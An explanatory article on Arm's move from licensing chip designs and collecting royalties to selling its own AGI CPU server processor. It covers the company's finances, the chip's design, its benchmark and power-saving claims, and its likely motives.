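# Arm's move from licensing chip designs to selling its own chips

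## How Arm earned money from licences and royalties

Arm Holdings is a British company, based in Cambridge, that designs processors. For more than three decades it sold other companies the right to use its designs, and those companies made and sold the chips. On 24 March 2026 it added the AGI CPU, a finished data center processor that it sells under its own name. Several of its licensees already sell or run their own data center processors.

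Arm sells rights to two separate kinds of property, its instruction set architecture and its core designs. An instruction set architecture is the fixed list of commands a processor responds to, such as adding two numbers or fetching a value from memory. Software reaches the processor as long strings of these commands, so a program built for one architecture must be rebuilt or translated to run on another. Arm owns one of the two architectures that dominate computing. The other is x86, which Intel and AMD use and which was long the standard in servers. A core is the part of the processor that carries out the instructions. A phone has a handful of cores, while a server chip has dozens or hundreds. Many different cores can run the same instruction set.

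According to the company's *Annual Report and Consolidated Financial Statements* (2026), more than 99% of the smartphones sold in the year to 31 March 2026 contained Arm's processor designs, and its customers have shipped over 350 billion Arm-based chips in all.

### One chip, from design to royalty

A cloud company that wants its own server processor can license a core that Arm has already designed, probably one from Neoverse, Arm's family of cores for data centers. The company pays a licence fee, and Arm supplies files that describe the core's logic in a form that chip-design software can read. The licence is normally non-exclusive, so other companies can license the same core. It covers specified uses, either for a fixed term or permanently. Arm also provides technical support and bug fixes for an agreed period.

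The licensee's own engineers then take over, because a core can do little alone. It needs memory controllers, connections to other chips, circuits that regulate voltage, and an interconnect, which SiliconANGLE (2026) describes as a kind of miniature network that links the cores into a functioning CPU. Arm sells many of these parts too, but the licensee chooses among them, decides how many cores to use, fits everything together and tests the result. The licensee sends the finished layout to a foundry, which manufactures chips to other firms' designs. The largest foundry is TSMC of Taiwan. Arm's part in the manufacturing is to work with the foundries beforehand so that its designs suit their processes.

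The foundry delivers the chips to the licensee, which sells them or, as in this example, installs them in its own data centers. Arm then begins to earn its second stream of income, a royalty on each chip, which it books in the quarter in which the licensee ships the chip. Because Arm does not handle the chips, it uses past sales, customers' forecasts and market research to estimate how many were shipped, and corrects the estimate when the licensee reports its shipments. It sometimes audits the licensee.

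The royalty is often a percentage of the chip's price. At the launch, Jason Child, Arm's chief financial officer, gave investors a round figure of about 5% for a core. Arm disclosed in its US filing for the year to March 2025 that the rate generally falls as a licensee's sales volume rises, though the royalty never drops below an agreed minimum sum per chip. Chip prices also tend to fall over the life of a generation, so a design that is several years old usually brings in less per chip than it did when new. Arm's royalties therefore grow only if licensees ship more chips or move to newer designs on better terms for Arm.

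Arm says its royalties rose in the last fiscal year mainly because of a shift to products with higher royalty rates. Armv9, the current version of its instruction set, carries roughly double the rate of its predecessor, Armv8, according to Child. Arm was therefore already finding ways to take a larger share of each chip's value before it sold any chips of its own.

Royalties begin years after the licence fee because a chip takes that long to develop. The chip can then stay in production for a decade or more, so Arm may still be collecting royalties in the 2040s on a licence it signs today. Child told the same audience that contracts already in force set the rates for about 70% of the royalties Arm expects to collect between April 2026 and March 2031.

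### What each licence leaves the licensee to do

The cloud company in the example took a core licence, which let it put an Arm-designed core into its own chip. Amazon's Graviton processors use Arm's cores this way. The licensee cannot redesign the core, but it has wide freedom in designing the rest of the chip and has to pay engineers to do that work.

With a compute subsystem, or CSS, Arm does much of that work itself. It combines the cores with the interconnect and other supporting parts, tests the assembly and licenses it as one block. The licensee adds the parts specific to its product, such as the connections to its memory and accelerators, and still has to take the whole chip through manufacture. It gets to market sooner but pays about twice the royalty rate. Microsoft built its Cobalt server processors on a Neoverse subsystem. Arm (2026) reported that by February 2026 it had signed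 21 CSS licences with 12 companies, and that five customers were shipping chips based on them.

An architecture licence gives the holder the specification of the instruction set and the right to design its own cores to run it. Programs written for Arm also run on these cores, but the licensee must design the cores and pay for that work. Few companies have the engineers to do this, though Qualcomm, which makes smartphone chips, does. Arm says these agreements last from three to 20 years, during which it must supply each new version of the architecture as it comes out. It therefore defers part of the licence revenue in its accounts until it has delivered those versions.

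Customers pay for access either by licensing a single design or by subscribing. Arm Total Access, the larger subscription, gives customers a broad range of current designs and rights to future ones. Arm had 56 of these agreements at the end of March 2026, up from 44 a year before. Another 329 customers were on Arm Flexible Access, a cheaper arrangement that lets a company experiment with designs and pay the full licence fee only for those it takes to manufacture. Arm treats both counts as an early sign of future royalties.

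A compute subsystem is already close to a complete processor. In its US filing for the year to March 2025, before it had announced any chip of its own, Arm said it was exploring further steps: subsystems with the physical layout already done, then chiplets (small pieces of silicon that a manufacturer joins into a larger chip), then complete chips. The AGI CPU is the last step on this path, which Arm had been following for some time. Arm's accounts show why it is the largest step commercially, though it may not be the largest technically.

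### A business with almost no stock

Arm had revenue of $4,920 million in its fiscal year 2026 (FY26), which ended on 31 March 2026. Arm's chief executive, Rene Haas (2026), breaks down this revenue in *Capturing AI Demand*, a message in the annual report of Arm's parent company, SoftBank.

| | FY26 revenue | Share of total | Growth on the year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Royalties | $2,613 million | 53% | 20.5% |
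| Licences and other | $2,307 million | 47% | 25.4% |
| Total | $4,920 million | 100% | 22.8% |

SoftBank calls the same twelve months "fiscal 2025". "Other" includes support, training and development tools, and is the smaller part of its revenue line.

Arm's cost of sales on that revenue was $127 million, which left a gross margin, the share of revenue that remains after the cost of making the product, of 97.4%. Haas puts it at 98.2% because he uses Arm's non-GAAP figures, which exclude some costs, mainly employees' share-based pay. Either margin would be implausibly high for a manufacturer, but Arm can achieve it because licensing a finished core to a second customer costs little more than the support Arm has promised, and each additional chip built around that core costs Arm nothing.

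The licensee bears the expenses that would normally lower such a margin. It pays the foundry, holds the chips until they sell, and takes the loss if they don't. At the end of FY26, Arm's entire inventory was $3 million, less than a day's revenue. A slump in chip sales would still reduce Arm's royalties, but it would not leave Arm with a large stock of unsold processors.

Arm spends heavily on engineers, and its accounts record this under research and development rather than cost of sales. Research and development came to $2,934 million in FY26, or 60% of revenue. After that and administrative costs, Arm had an operating profit of $695 million, about 14% of revenue. (The non-GAAP operating margin was 43%, and most of the difference is again pay in shares.) Arm has to spend most of this money before it knows how well a design will sell, but the cost is spread across all the companies that license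 the design. Arm therefore tells customers that each pays only a fraction of what it would cost to develop the same thing alone.

Licensing works best if everybody buys, including companies that compete with one another. Qualcomm and MediaTek compete for the same phone makers, while Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent out computing power to the same businesses, and all five are Arm customers. They could accept a common supplier because Arm sold no chips. Arm collected a royalty whether Qualcomm or MediaTek won an order. It was not perfectly indifferent to the outcome, since rates differ from one licence to another, but it had no product of its own to favour. This also made it less risky for licensees to tell Arm their plans, which they had to do to some degree if they wanted the right core to be ready in time. Child told investors that Arm has "visibility into our customers' roadmaps".

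Although Arm has many customers, the top five accounted for about 57% of its FY26 revenue. Two of those five are unusual: SoftBank, and Arm China, which distributes Arm's designs in China and passes on a percentage of the fees it collects.

### Who owns Arm

SoftBank, the Japanese technology investment group, bought Arm in 2016. In 2020 it agreed to sell the company to Nvidia, the leading maker of AI accelerators, but the two sides abandoned the deal in February 2022 after opposition from regulators, who worried about a chip maker owning its rivals' supplier. SoftBank instead listed Arm on Nasdaq in September 2023. It remains Arm's controlling shareholder and is also one of its largest customers. The ties became closer in April 2026, when SoftBank made Haas part-time chief executive of SoftBank Group International, alongside his job at Arm.

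### Was the AGI CPU Arm's first chip in 35 years?

Much of the coverage of the launch described it in similar terms. In *Arm Releases First-Ever Silicon Product to Solve Agentic AI Challenges*, Hertz (2026) called it a landmark in Arm's 35-year history and wrote of the company's "move into chip production". The 35 years are right, since Acorn Computers, Apple and the chip maker VLSI Technology founded Arm as a joint venture in November 1990, but the rest of the description needs some care.

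The first Arm processor predates the company Arm. Engineers at Acorn, a Cambridge computer company, designed it, and VLSI manufactured it in 1985. Acorn went on to sell computers built around the chip's successors, and licensing the architecture became the main business only when Arm was founded.

Arm had also put its own designs into silicon during those 35 years. Chip designers routinely have a foundry make test chips to check that a design behaves as the simulations predict, and Arm has supplied some of its chips to outsiders. Its Juno board of 2014 had an Arm-designed chip that programmers could use to prepare software for a new generation of cores. In 2022 it began supplying researchers with Morello, a prototype processor for experiments in computer security. These chips were development tools, supplied in small numbers and not intended for production use. A year before the launch, Arm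 had also disclosed that it had advised on or designed chips for certain customers and other companies, including affiliates of SoftBank.

Arm (2026) made a narrower claim in its launch announcement, that it was extending its platform to "production silicon products" for the first time. This is accurate, although "production" does not mean that Arm now has a factory. TSMC manufactures the AGI CPU, just as it makes chips for many of Arm's licensees.

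With the AGI CPU, Arm takes the role that the cloud company had in the example above. It turns its own cores into a complete processor, orders the chips from the foundry and sells them. It keeps the full price minus the cost of the chips, instead of receiving a percentage. It also takes on the risks that a licensee bears. In its annual report, Arm now warns shareholders about manufacturing defects, up-front purchase commitments, dependence on memory suppliers, and inventory that it may not be able to sell. It also warns that customers who see a conflict of interest may share less with it or look for another architecture. Customers can still license a core or a compute subsystem as before.

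## What the AGI CPU is and what Arm claims for it

The AGI CPU is a general-purpose server processor that runs operating systems, databases and ordinary programs, as Intel's and AMD's server chips do. It is not an AI accelerator, and despite its name it contains no artificial general intelligence (the usual meaning of AGI: AI that can match people at most mental work). At the launch, a reporter asked Haas whether AGI was more than a name and what it implied about the arrival of such AI. In Arm's (2026) transcript, Haas answered that CPUs and AI would both be everywhere and that the name "felt right", but he said nothing about timing.

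A language model writes its output in tokens, or short pieces of text, and each token takes billions of multiplications. An accelerator does these in parallel, while the CPU assigns tasks to processors, fetches the data and runs the software around the model. Referring to one type of accelerator, the LPU, Haas told investors that "LPUs generate tokens, CPUs distribute the tokens," according to Arm's transcript. The AGI CPU's cores have instructions for the low-precision arithmetic of neural networks, so it can run small models without an accelerator, but Arm sells it mainly as the processor that coordinates the work.

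### The parts of the chip

The processor consists of two identical chiplets in one package. Arm described them in detail in August 2026 at Hot Chips, a yearly conference for chip designers. According to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026), each chiplet has 50 billion transistors, 70 Neoverse V3 cores and six memory channels, and the link between the two carries 2 terabytes per second. TSMC makes the chiplets on a version of its 3nm process.

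The AGI CPU uses existing cores. The Next Platform's *Arm Comes Full Circle With Homegrown, AI-Tuned Server CPU* (2026) explains that Arm started from CSS V3, a compute subsystem it already offered to licensees, to get the project with Meta moving quickly. CSS V3 had 64 cores per chiplet and an older generation of PCIe, the standard connection between a processor and the other devices in a server.

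Arm put cores and memory controllers together on each chiplet, so a request for data often doesn't have to cross to another chiplet. AMD, Intel and now Nvidia put the two on separate chiplets, which lets them pack more cores into a package. Mohamed Awad, who runs Arm's cloud AI business, says any core can reach any of the chip's memory in under 100 nanoseconds. Short delays matter for programs that keep stopping to fetch data, as the programs that agents run often do.

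The twelve memory channels determine how much data can reach the cores each second. With the fastest memory the chip supports, each channel makes 8.8 billion transfers a second of 8 bytes each, for a total of 845 gigabytes per second, or about 6.2 for each of 136 cores. Tom's Hardware noted in August that memory this fast was not yet on the market. Memory at 6.4 billion transfers a second, a common speed in current servers, would give each core about 4.5 gigabytes per second, which is within the range of four to six that Awad considers ideal for agent work.

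Arm's core runs one stream of instructions (a thread) at a time, whereas many x86 cores run two so that one can use the core while the other waits. Awad argues that two threads would have to share the core's memory bandwidth, and that expensive accelerators might then sit idle waiting for a slowed thread. Each chip has 96 lanes of PCIe 6 for accelerators, network cards and storage. Those lanes also support CXL 3.0, a protocol that lets a server add memory beyond what the twelve memory channels can hold.

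Arm lists three versions in its product brief:

| | 136 cores | 128 cores | 64 cores |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Arm optimised it for | Most cores | Total cost of ownership | Most memory per core |
| Maximum clock speed | 3.5 GHz | 3.5 GHz | 3.7 GHz |
| Memory bandwidth per core | 6 GB/s | 6.3 GB/s | 13 GB/s |
| Preset power | 300 W | 300 W | 300 W |

The versions explain most of the confusion over the number of cores. The two chiplets have 140 cores between them, and Arm sells the chip with at most 136 of them working. Arm has not said why, but chipmakers usually do this to allow for manufacturing defects. If only 68 of the 70 cores on a chiplet have to work, Arm can still sell one with two faulty cores. In March The Next Platform tried to count the cores in a photograph of the chip and could not arrive at 136, though it suspected that Arm was switching some off. The "128 core device" that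 Awad mentioned at the launch matches the middle version, and Arm used the same figure again on its July results call.

The 300 watts is a setting that the buyer can adjust within a range. At the launch, a writer from the website Chips and Cheese asked why the product brief gave 420 watts as the upper limit, and Awad thought it might be a typo. The current brief gives no upper limit. The number matters because Arm's case for the chip depends largely on its power use.

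### What the chip is for

Suppose a company asks an AI agent to fix a bug in its software. The model, running on accelerators, requests a file, and a CPU opens it and returns the text. The model then proposes a change. The CPU sets up a sandbox, a sealed-off space where a program can do no damage, compiles the software there and runs its tests. The model reads the results and tries again, perhaps dozens of times.

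Arm puts the most emphasis on using the CPU to run these tools and programs, and it envisages whole racks of CPUs beside the racks of accelerators. Ravi Malhotra, who directs Arm's cloud AI solutions architecture, told 陶 (2026), in *智能体AI重写CPU考卷*, that the load varies considerably between kinds of agent. Compiling and testing code keeps a core busy for a long time, so a server may handle only one or two agents per core before it becomes too slow. A personal assistant mostly makes brief requests to websites and databases, so a core can serve more assistants.

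The chip can also serve as a head node, which sits in the same server as the accelerators and directs them. It starts the server, loads the data and assigns work to the accelerators. The Korean accelerator maker Rebellions is using the chip this way in servers for SK Telecom, and Positron, an American accelerator company, also plans to use it as a head node.

Arm also sells the chip for ordinary server work, and at the launch it told investors about several early customers who want it for reasons that have little to do with AI. SAP, a business software company, runs its HANA database on Amazon's Graviton processors, but some of its customers' data has to stay in particular places, notably in Europe, so SAP wants a similar processor for its own data centers. Cloudflare, which carries and protects internet traffic for other companies, isn't big enough to design its own chip. F5 makes network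 appliances and uses Arm processors in the cheaper ones. No Arm chip on the open market was fast enough for its expensive models, so F5 has had to maintain two versions of its software.

Such customers should be able to move their programs easily. Awad told reporters that software tuned for the Neoverse-based processors of Amazon, Google or Microsoft "just works" on the AGI CPU, because the underlying design is the same. Arm and Meta did much of their early software work on rented cloud servers, before they had the chip.

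### Customers, system makers and later generations

Meta is the lead customer and helped develop the chip, which it will use alongside its own MTIA accelerators. In *Announcing Arm AGI CPU*, Awad names eight other launch partners: Cerebras, Cloudflare, F5, OpenAI, Positron, Rebellions, SAP and SK Telecom. Haas told investors that these were all customers whose orders would appear in Arm's backlog, not companies evaluating the chip. GamesBeat's *Arm unleashes new agentic AI designs* reports that by September 2026 Oracle and the cloud company Verda were also developing products around it. Volcano Engine, the cloud division of TikTok's owner ByteDance, was preparing to rent out agent sandboxes that run on the chip.

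Arm lists many more supporters than customers for the AGI CPU. More than 50 companies endorsed the launch, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, which all have their own Arm-based server processors. Arm prints their statements under the heading "Supporting partners", and none of the four commits to buying the chip. Amazon's statement is about its own Graviton processors, and neither Amazon nor Nvidia mentions the AGI CPU.

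Arm designed a reference server but does not make servers itself. It plans to contribute the design to the Open Compute Project, through which companies share data center hardware designs, so that manufacturers can copy or adapt it. ASRock Rack, Lenovo and Supermicro took orders for their own systems from launch day. SiliconANGLE reported that some manufacturers were already shipping servers, but Arm said only that customers could order them, and the processor was still at the sample stage.

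Customers who move their software to a new processor want to know that it will have successors. Arm's roadmap implies a new generation roughly every year but does not guarantee one. Awad told investors that customers had committed to the first two generations, with samples of the second due in 2027. He said Arm was still working out with customers what the third should be. For later chips, Arm is considering newer memory, the next version of PCIe, and NVLink, Nvidia's faster connection between chips. Haas expects customers to keep each processor for about five years, so a buyer may skip several generations.

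Licensees may get some of these features sooner. In September Arm announced CSS N4, a compute subsystem with PCIe 7 and up to 128 cores on a single die. Arm recommends CSS N4 to companies that want to build their own chip and get the most total work per watt, and the AGI CPU to companies that want a finished chip that responds quickly.

### Twice the performance per rack

Arm prefers to measure the chip by the rack, the cabinet that holds a data center's servers. Its reference server is a thin blade with two 136-core processors, and 30 blades fill a standard air-cooled rack, for a total of 8,160 cores. Arm and Supermicro have also designed a liquid-cooled rack for 336 processors, or 45,696 cores.

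The power figures are also consistent. At 300 watts each, the 60 processors in the air-cooled rack draw 18 of the 36 kilowatts available, and the 336 processors in the liquid-cooled rack draw about 101 of 200. Awad told reporters that the liquid-cooled rack consumed only 100 kilowatts, but the processors alone draw that much, and the memory, storage and network cards also need power.

These figures give the number of cores in a rack but don't measure how much work they do. At the launch, Awad claimed more than twice the performance per rack of the latest x86 systems, which a footnote attributed to Arm's internal estimates. Arm did not name the x86 processor or the programs behind the comparison. The Next Platform presumed that the processor was one of Intel's, and read from Arm's chart that one AGI CPU core did about 1.3 times as much work as one x86 thread. That spring, XPU.pub noted that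 Arm had provided no standard benchmarks and no systems for outsiders to test.

In October, Arm published a method for testing CPUs on agents' work, developed with Fujitsu, Meta and OpenAI. It also published results comparing the AGI CPU with AMD's EPYC 9755, a 128-core, 500-watt processor, on seven workloads. *Arm says its AGI CPU delivers nearly 2X the performance per rack* (Uko, 2026) reports that the AGI CPU led by an average of 20% per chip and nearly 100% in "modeled" rack performance.

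HardverFokusz.hu's *Az Arm bemutatta új AGI CPU-ját* (2026) gives four of the seven results. The AGI CPU was 97% faster on fastText, a program that sorts text into categories, and 13% faster on SWE-bench, in which an agent repairs faults in real software. It was 12% slower on the database MySQL and 5% slower on Milvus, a database that AI systems use to look up related passages. The fastText result raises the average a lot. Without it, the average lead falls to between 7% and 10%, depending on how Arm calculated the average and assuming that it weighted all seven results equally.

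Most of the advantage per rack comes from Arm's servers using less power. The model is based on a 24-kilowatt rack, which can hold 13 AMD servers at 1,700 watts each or 21 to 23 Arm servers. Arm fits 1.6 to 1.8 times as many servers in the rack, and multiplying that by its 20% lead per chip gives 1.9 to 2.1 times the performance. By the same calculation, an Arm rack would beat an AMD rack on MySQL by 40% or more, even though Arm's individual chip performs worse than AMD's on it.

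How much this matters to a buyer depends on whether it is short of power. A company that has run out of power, as many data center operators have, gets about twice the work from the same supply. A company with power to spare would have to buy 60 to 80% more servers, with memory and network cards for each, to get the same result, so the 20% per chip figure and the price are better guides for it.

Signal65, an analyst firm, wrote a report supporting Arm's results but did not run its own hardware tests. Meta and OpenAI, which helped with the method, are customers for the chip. Malhotra presents the method as a starting point for the industry rather than a formal standard, and advises customers to pick the tests that resemble their own work, which is sensible because the fastText and MySQL results are so far apart. *Arm fits up to 23 AGI CPU servers* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that, in a separate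 test, the AGI CPU started sandboxes up to 45% faster than another AMD processor, the EPYC 9965.

Arm also compared the AGI CPU with a chip that AMD is replacing. AMD's *Agentic AI* describes the next series, EPYC 9006 or "Venice", which TSMC makes on its newer 2nm process. Venice has up to 256 cores and 16 memory channels, compared with the AGI CPU's 136 and 12. AMD's claims for Venice include a 20% lead over Nvidia's Vera processor, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD’s 256-core Epyc 9996 ‘Venice’ claims up to a 3.4x jump*. Arm's October results do not cover Venice, and they could look quite different if they did.

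### Up to $10 billion saved per gigawatt

At the launch, Arm claimed that the chip could save up to $10 billion in capital spending for each gigawatt of data center capacity. When an investor asked how, Haas declined to give the whole formula but named its main inputs. He said that a one-gigawatt data center costs about $50 billion, that agents will raise the number of CPU cores in it from 30 million to 120 million, and that Arm's processors use about half as much power as x86 processors. He first put the savings at $20 billion, then corrected the figure to $10 billion.

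Arm's figure follows from Haas's inputs. At 136 cores per chip, 120 million cores require about 882,000 chips, which draw 265 megawatts at 300 watts each. If x86 processors need twice that power, choosing Arm saves 265 megawatts. At $50 billion per gigawatt, the saving is worth about $13 billion, which is more than Arm claims.

Most of the uncertainty in the result comes from the inputs. The table shows how the result changes as they vary, with the AGI CPU held at 2.2 watts per core.

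| CPU cores per gigawatt | Power of each x86 core | Power saved | Value at $50 million per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 million | 4.4 W (twice Arm's) | 265 MW | $13.2 billion |
| 120 million | 3.9 W (AMD EPYC 9755, Intel Xeon 6980P) | 204 MW | $10.2 billion |
| 120 million | 2.3 W (Intel "Sierra Forest") | 10 MW | $0.5 billion |
| 30 million | 4.4 W (twice Arm's) | 66 MW | $3.3 billion |

The 120 million cores are a forecast, which Haas calls conservative. He says such a data center has 30 million today, and with that number the saving would be three-quarters smaller. Operators also seem unlikely to build the x86 data center in this comparison, since its CPUs would use 529 megawatts, more than half of the total supply, and leave too little for the accelerators they are supposed to serve. Operators would probably install fewer CPUs instead.

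The factor of two is roughly right for the x86 processors with the fastest cores. Intel also makes server chips with smaller, lower-power cores, and The Next Platform calculated that the 144-core Sierra Forest uses 2.3 watts per core, almost the same as Arm's chip. At the launch, a journalist from The Register asked Awad about these Intel chips. Awad replied that they had too little memory bandwidth and slower cores. If he is right, a data center would need more of them for the same work, and Arm's power saving would be larger than the table suggests. Confirming this would require benchmarks of work per watt.

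Pricing each megawatt at $50 million is also generous, because the $50 billion covers everything in the data center, and much of that money goes to accelerators. An operator whose CPUs need less power can build smaller power and cooling systems, but it still has to buy the same accelerators. If it uses the spare power to run more accelerators, it gets more computing but also spends more. Spread over 882,000 chips, $10 billion is more than $11,000 per chip. Arm told investors that comparable x86 processors sell for just under $2,000 and that its own price was probably not far from that.

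### No outside tests yet

As of early December 2026, no one has published independent benchmarks of the AGI CPU against current processors from AMD, Intel or Nvidia. All the performance figures come from Arm or from analysts using Arm's data.

Nvidia's Vera, which also runs Arm's instruction set but uses cores Nvidia designed itself, has had such tests. Michael Larabel of Phoronix, a website that tests hardware, ran a broad set of programs on it and found it 10% faster on average than AMD's EPYC 9575F, according to an Nvidia post quoting his review. Tom's Hardware's *Benchmarking Nvidia’s Vera CPU for the data center* reports its own comparison of Vera with Intel and AMD chips.

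Arm compares the AGI CPU only with x86 processors. According to The Next Platform, it has no choice, because the other Arm server processors belong to its licensees and Arm can hardly advertise that its chip beats its customers' chips. A buyer who has already decided on Arm will want to know how the AGI CPU compares with Vera, but so far only Vera has outside measurements.

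## Why Arm decided to sell chips

Arm launched the AGI CPU knowing that it would compete with some of its own licensees. Its executives usually say Arm made the chip because customers asked for it. Haas told reporters at the launch that this was reason "number zero", according to Arm's transcript (Arm, 2026). Arm also expects AI agents to need far more CPUs, and it collects only a small part of a chip's price in royalties. Its executives talk less about two other likely motives, slow growth in phones and SoftBank's ambitions. Evidence from a lawsuit also suggests that Haas already wanted Arm to sell chips more than three years before he says Meta asked for the chip.

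### Meta's request

Awad told investors that Arm's cloud team had concentrated on the handful of companies that buy the most computing. All of them except Meta already had Arm-based processors, so the team tried to win Meta over by offering it core designs and a compute subsystem. According to Arm's transcript, Meta liked the offer but said it was "not in a position to go off and build a CPU".

Meta does design chips, including its MTIA accelerators, so the obstacle was probably its priorities. In *An Interview with Arm CEO Rene Haas About Selling Chips*, Haas told the technology writer Ben Thompson that he thought Meta had weighed the return on its engineers' time, since many of them were busy with MTIA and other projects. He estimated that a compute subsystem already contains about 95% of the licensed designs that go into such a chip. Finishing the rest would have taken Meta's engineers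 a lot of time and produced a processor much like the one Arm could supply. Arm asked whether it could sell the chip to other companies too, and Meta agreed.

Meta (2026) confirmed part of this account in its own announcement, writing that its data centers were outgrowing traditional CPUs and that it would develop several generations of processors with Arm. Meta clearly wanted the chip, but it did not say in the announcement which company first suggested that Arm should make it.

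In SoftBank's *Arm Business Briefing Q&A* (2026), Ian Thornton, a vice president of investor relations at Arm, said other companies were in a similar position. Amazon, Google and Microsoft keep their Arm-based processors for their own data centers, so a company like Cloudflare or SAP can't buy one. Thornton said no chip company had filled this gap because the processors consist largely of Arm's technology, which leaves a chip company little to add and little reason to enter the market. Arm already owns the technology, so it can enter easily.

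The gap in the market was real but smaller than Arm suggests. Ampere, an American chip company that SoftBank now owns, had been selling Arm-based server processors on the open market since 2018, although Haas told Thompson that before the AGI CPU, a company like SAP had "no option at all" for its own data centers. F5's complaint that none of the available Arm chips was fast enough for its best products is more credible. At the investor session, an analyst asked whether the large cloud companies had first approached Arm's existing licensees for such a chip. Haas and Awad talked about Arm's own discussions with Meta but did not answer that part of the question.

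### Why agents need more CPUs

After a chatbot answers, the data center has almost nothing to do for that user while they read the answer and type a reply. An agent fills much of that pause with work for a CPU, then sends the result straight back to the model.

The number of CPU cores that AI agents keep busy depends on how often the model hands over a task and how long each task takes. If the accelerators in a data center hand over 10,000 tasks a second, and each task occupies one core for three seconds, an average of 30,000 cores will be busy. If agents take on harder tasks that last 12 seconds each, the same accelerators will need 120,000 cores. Faster accelerators also increase demand, because they finish their part sooner and hand over more tasks per second.

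A shortage of CPU cores would make agents wait and could leave expensive accelerators idle, so an operator has good reason to buy a few more CPUs than it strictly needs. Awad pointed out that agents also add to demand by sending requests to ordinary websites, business programs and network equipment. All of these run on CPUs, often in someone else's data center.

Arm has not published the calculation behind its forecast that CPU cores per gigawatt will rise from 30 million to 120 million. The example above shows that such a number depends heavily on task length, which differs greatly between coding agents and personal assistants. The forecast also depends on operators giving up power they could use for accelerators. At the AGI CPU's 2.2 watts per core, the CPUs' share of a gigawatt would rise from about 7% to 26%.

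In March 2026 Arm forecast that the market for data center CPUs would be worth more than $100 billion a year by FY31. Haas recalled in Arm's *Q1 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) that the figure had surprised people, because most other forecasts at the time were around $50 billion to $60 billion. Arm's forecast looked cautious four months later, when an analyst on the same call said that AMD had just forecast $220 billion by the end of the decade, with agents as the largest contributor, ahead of traditional servers and head nodes. Child said that if Arm kept the market share it had assumed in March, its chip revenue could be much higher than planned. That share was about 15%, which would be $33 billion of the market AMD forecast.

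AMD and Arm both sell CPUs, so both have a stake in their forecasts. Shipments give some independent support. Arm's licensees took six years to ship their first billion Neoverse cores and only nine months for the next 500 million. Part of that growth comes from cloud companies replacing x86 processors, which they would have done to some extent without agents. Other chip companies have also changed their plans. Haas told investors that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had not thought of himself as having a CPU business six months before announcing one. By July, Qualcomm had also announced a data center CPU. Their entry suggests that the demand is real, but also means the market won't stay underserved for long.

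AI agents probably explain the size of Arm's plans better than they explain its original decision to sell chips. Haas told investors that customers had pulled Arm towards making a chip "even before the agentic stuff took off". He told Thompson that in the spring of 2025, about a year before the launch, Arm began to notice the steep rise in the number of cores its customers wanted. By then Haas had been thinking about selling chips for at least three years.

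### A tenth of the chip's price

Child told investors that licensing limits Arm's possible customers for data center CPUs to the large cloud companies that build their own. If Arm supplied all of them with compute subsystems at a 10% royalty, it would earn $2.4 billion a year. The chips would be worth $24 billion, and by selling finished chips Arm could compete for the whole amount. It could also sell to data center operators that don't design chips. Including these extra customers and five years of growth, Child estimated a market of more than $100 billion in FY31.

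Comparing $2.4 billion with $100 billion overstates the effect of selling chips instead of licensing designs. That change accounts for the increase from $2.4 billion to $24 billion, and the rest comes from market growth, which would increase Arm's royalties too. A 10% royalty on the entire market in FY31 would bring in $10 billion, a tenth of the $100 billion in chip sales. Arm could not collect that much in royalties, because Intel and AMD use x86 and pay Arm no royalty on those processors. Arm also doesn't expect to win most of the $100 billion in chip sales. Thornton said that its target of $15 billion assumes that Amazon, Google and Microsoft buy no AGI CPUs. The chip sales figures are also revenue, and Arm has to pay for manufacturing out of them.

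Even so, a tenfold gap is large, and Arm had been trying for years to close it by charging higher royalties. Reuters' *Tech supplier Arm plans to hike prices* (2025) described a plan, initially called "Picasso", to increase Arm's annual smartphone revenue by about $1 billion over roughly ten years. The report drew on sealed testimony and documents from the December 2024 trial of Arm's lawsuit against Qualcomm. In August 2019 Arm's executives discussed raising royalty rates by 300%, which would have quadrupled them. Much of the increase was to come from ready-made designs using Armv9.

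This plan had a weakness because some of Arm's largest customers didn't need the ready-made designs. Apple and Qualcomm can design their own cores under architecture licences, so they could avoid at least some of the increases. In 2021, on the day Qualcomm bought Nuvia, a start-up that designed its own Arm-compatible cores, Haas complained in a company chat of "rough legacy agreements" with Qualcomm and "Fender", Arm's code name for Apple.

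Selling finished chips lets Arm grow without renegotiating old contracts, though it brings in no more money from Apple's phones or Qualcomm's chips. Without Arm's chip, Meta, for example, would have had to build a processor or buy one from another company, and Arm would have earned at most a royalty on it. If the AGI CPU replaces an Intel or AMD processor, Arm earns the price of a chip on a sale that would have earned it nothing.

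### Slow growth in phones

Arm can't gain much market share in smartphones, because nearly all of them already contain its designs. Child's forecasts for the markets where Arm's technology could be used show why the company looked elsewhere. The forecasts cover the value of logic chips, such as CPUs and accelerators, but not memory.

| Market | March 2026 | FY31 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
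| Phones, consumer electronics and small connected devices | $180 billion | $250 billion | about 7% |
| Cars and robots | $25 billion | $50 billion | about 15% |
| Data centers and networks | $330 billion | $1.2 trillion | about 30% |

Most of the growth in the last row comes from accelerators, which the AGI CPU does not compete with. Thornton put the accelerator market at about $250 billion in 2026 and more than $1 trillion in FY31. Without accelerators, the total is about $80 billion today and between $155 billion and $200 billion in FY31, or growth of 14 to 20% a year. These are rough figures, but CPUs and network chips would still grow at least twice as fast as chips for phones and other small devices.

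The outlook for phones worsened after the launch. In July, Haas said forecasts showed smartphone sales falling by a double-digit percentage in 2026 as memory prices rose, though higher royalty rates were still protecting Arm's income.

Slow growth in phones gave Arm a good reason to expand in data centers, but it could have done that by continuing to license designs to cloud companies. Its data center royalties were already more than doubling each year. Selling chips meant competing with those companies, and Arm needed the higher income per chip as well to justify that risk. Haas seems to have no similar plan for phones. When Thompson asked whether Arm would ever sell a smartphone chip, Haas said he didn't know, but that Arm was looking for underserved markets and phones were "pretty well served".

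### SoftBank's plans for AI hardware

SoftBank owns almost 90% of Arm, and its founder, Masayoshi Son, chairs Arm's board. The Financial Times' *Arm to start making server CPUs in-house* (2025) reports that Son had long pushed Arm to make more money from its intellectual property. He had financial reasons for this. Fortune (2022) reported that after Arm's sale to Nvidia fell through that year, SoftBank wanted to list Arm on the stock market at an exceptionally high valuation, just as SoftBank's Vision Fund posted a $27 billion loss.

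By February 2025 investors valued Arm at $160 billion, or about 40 times its revenue for the fiscal year that was ending. That price makes sense only if they expect profits to grow very quickly for a long time. A $15 billion chip business would make the valuation much easier to justify, though neither Son nor Haas has said publicly that this is why Arm sells chips.

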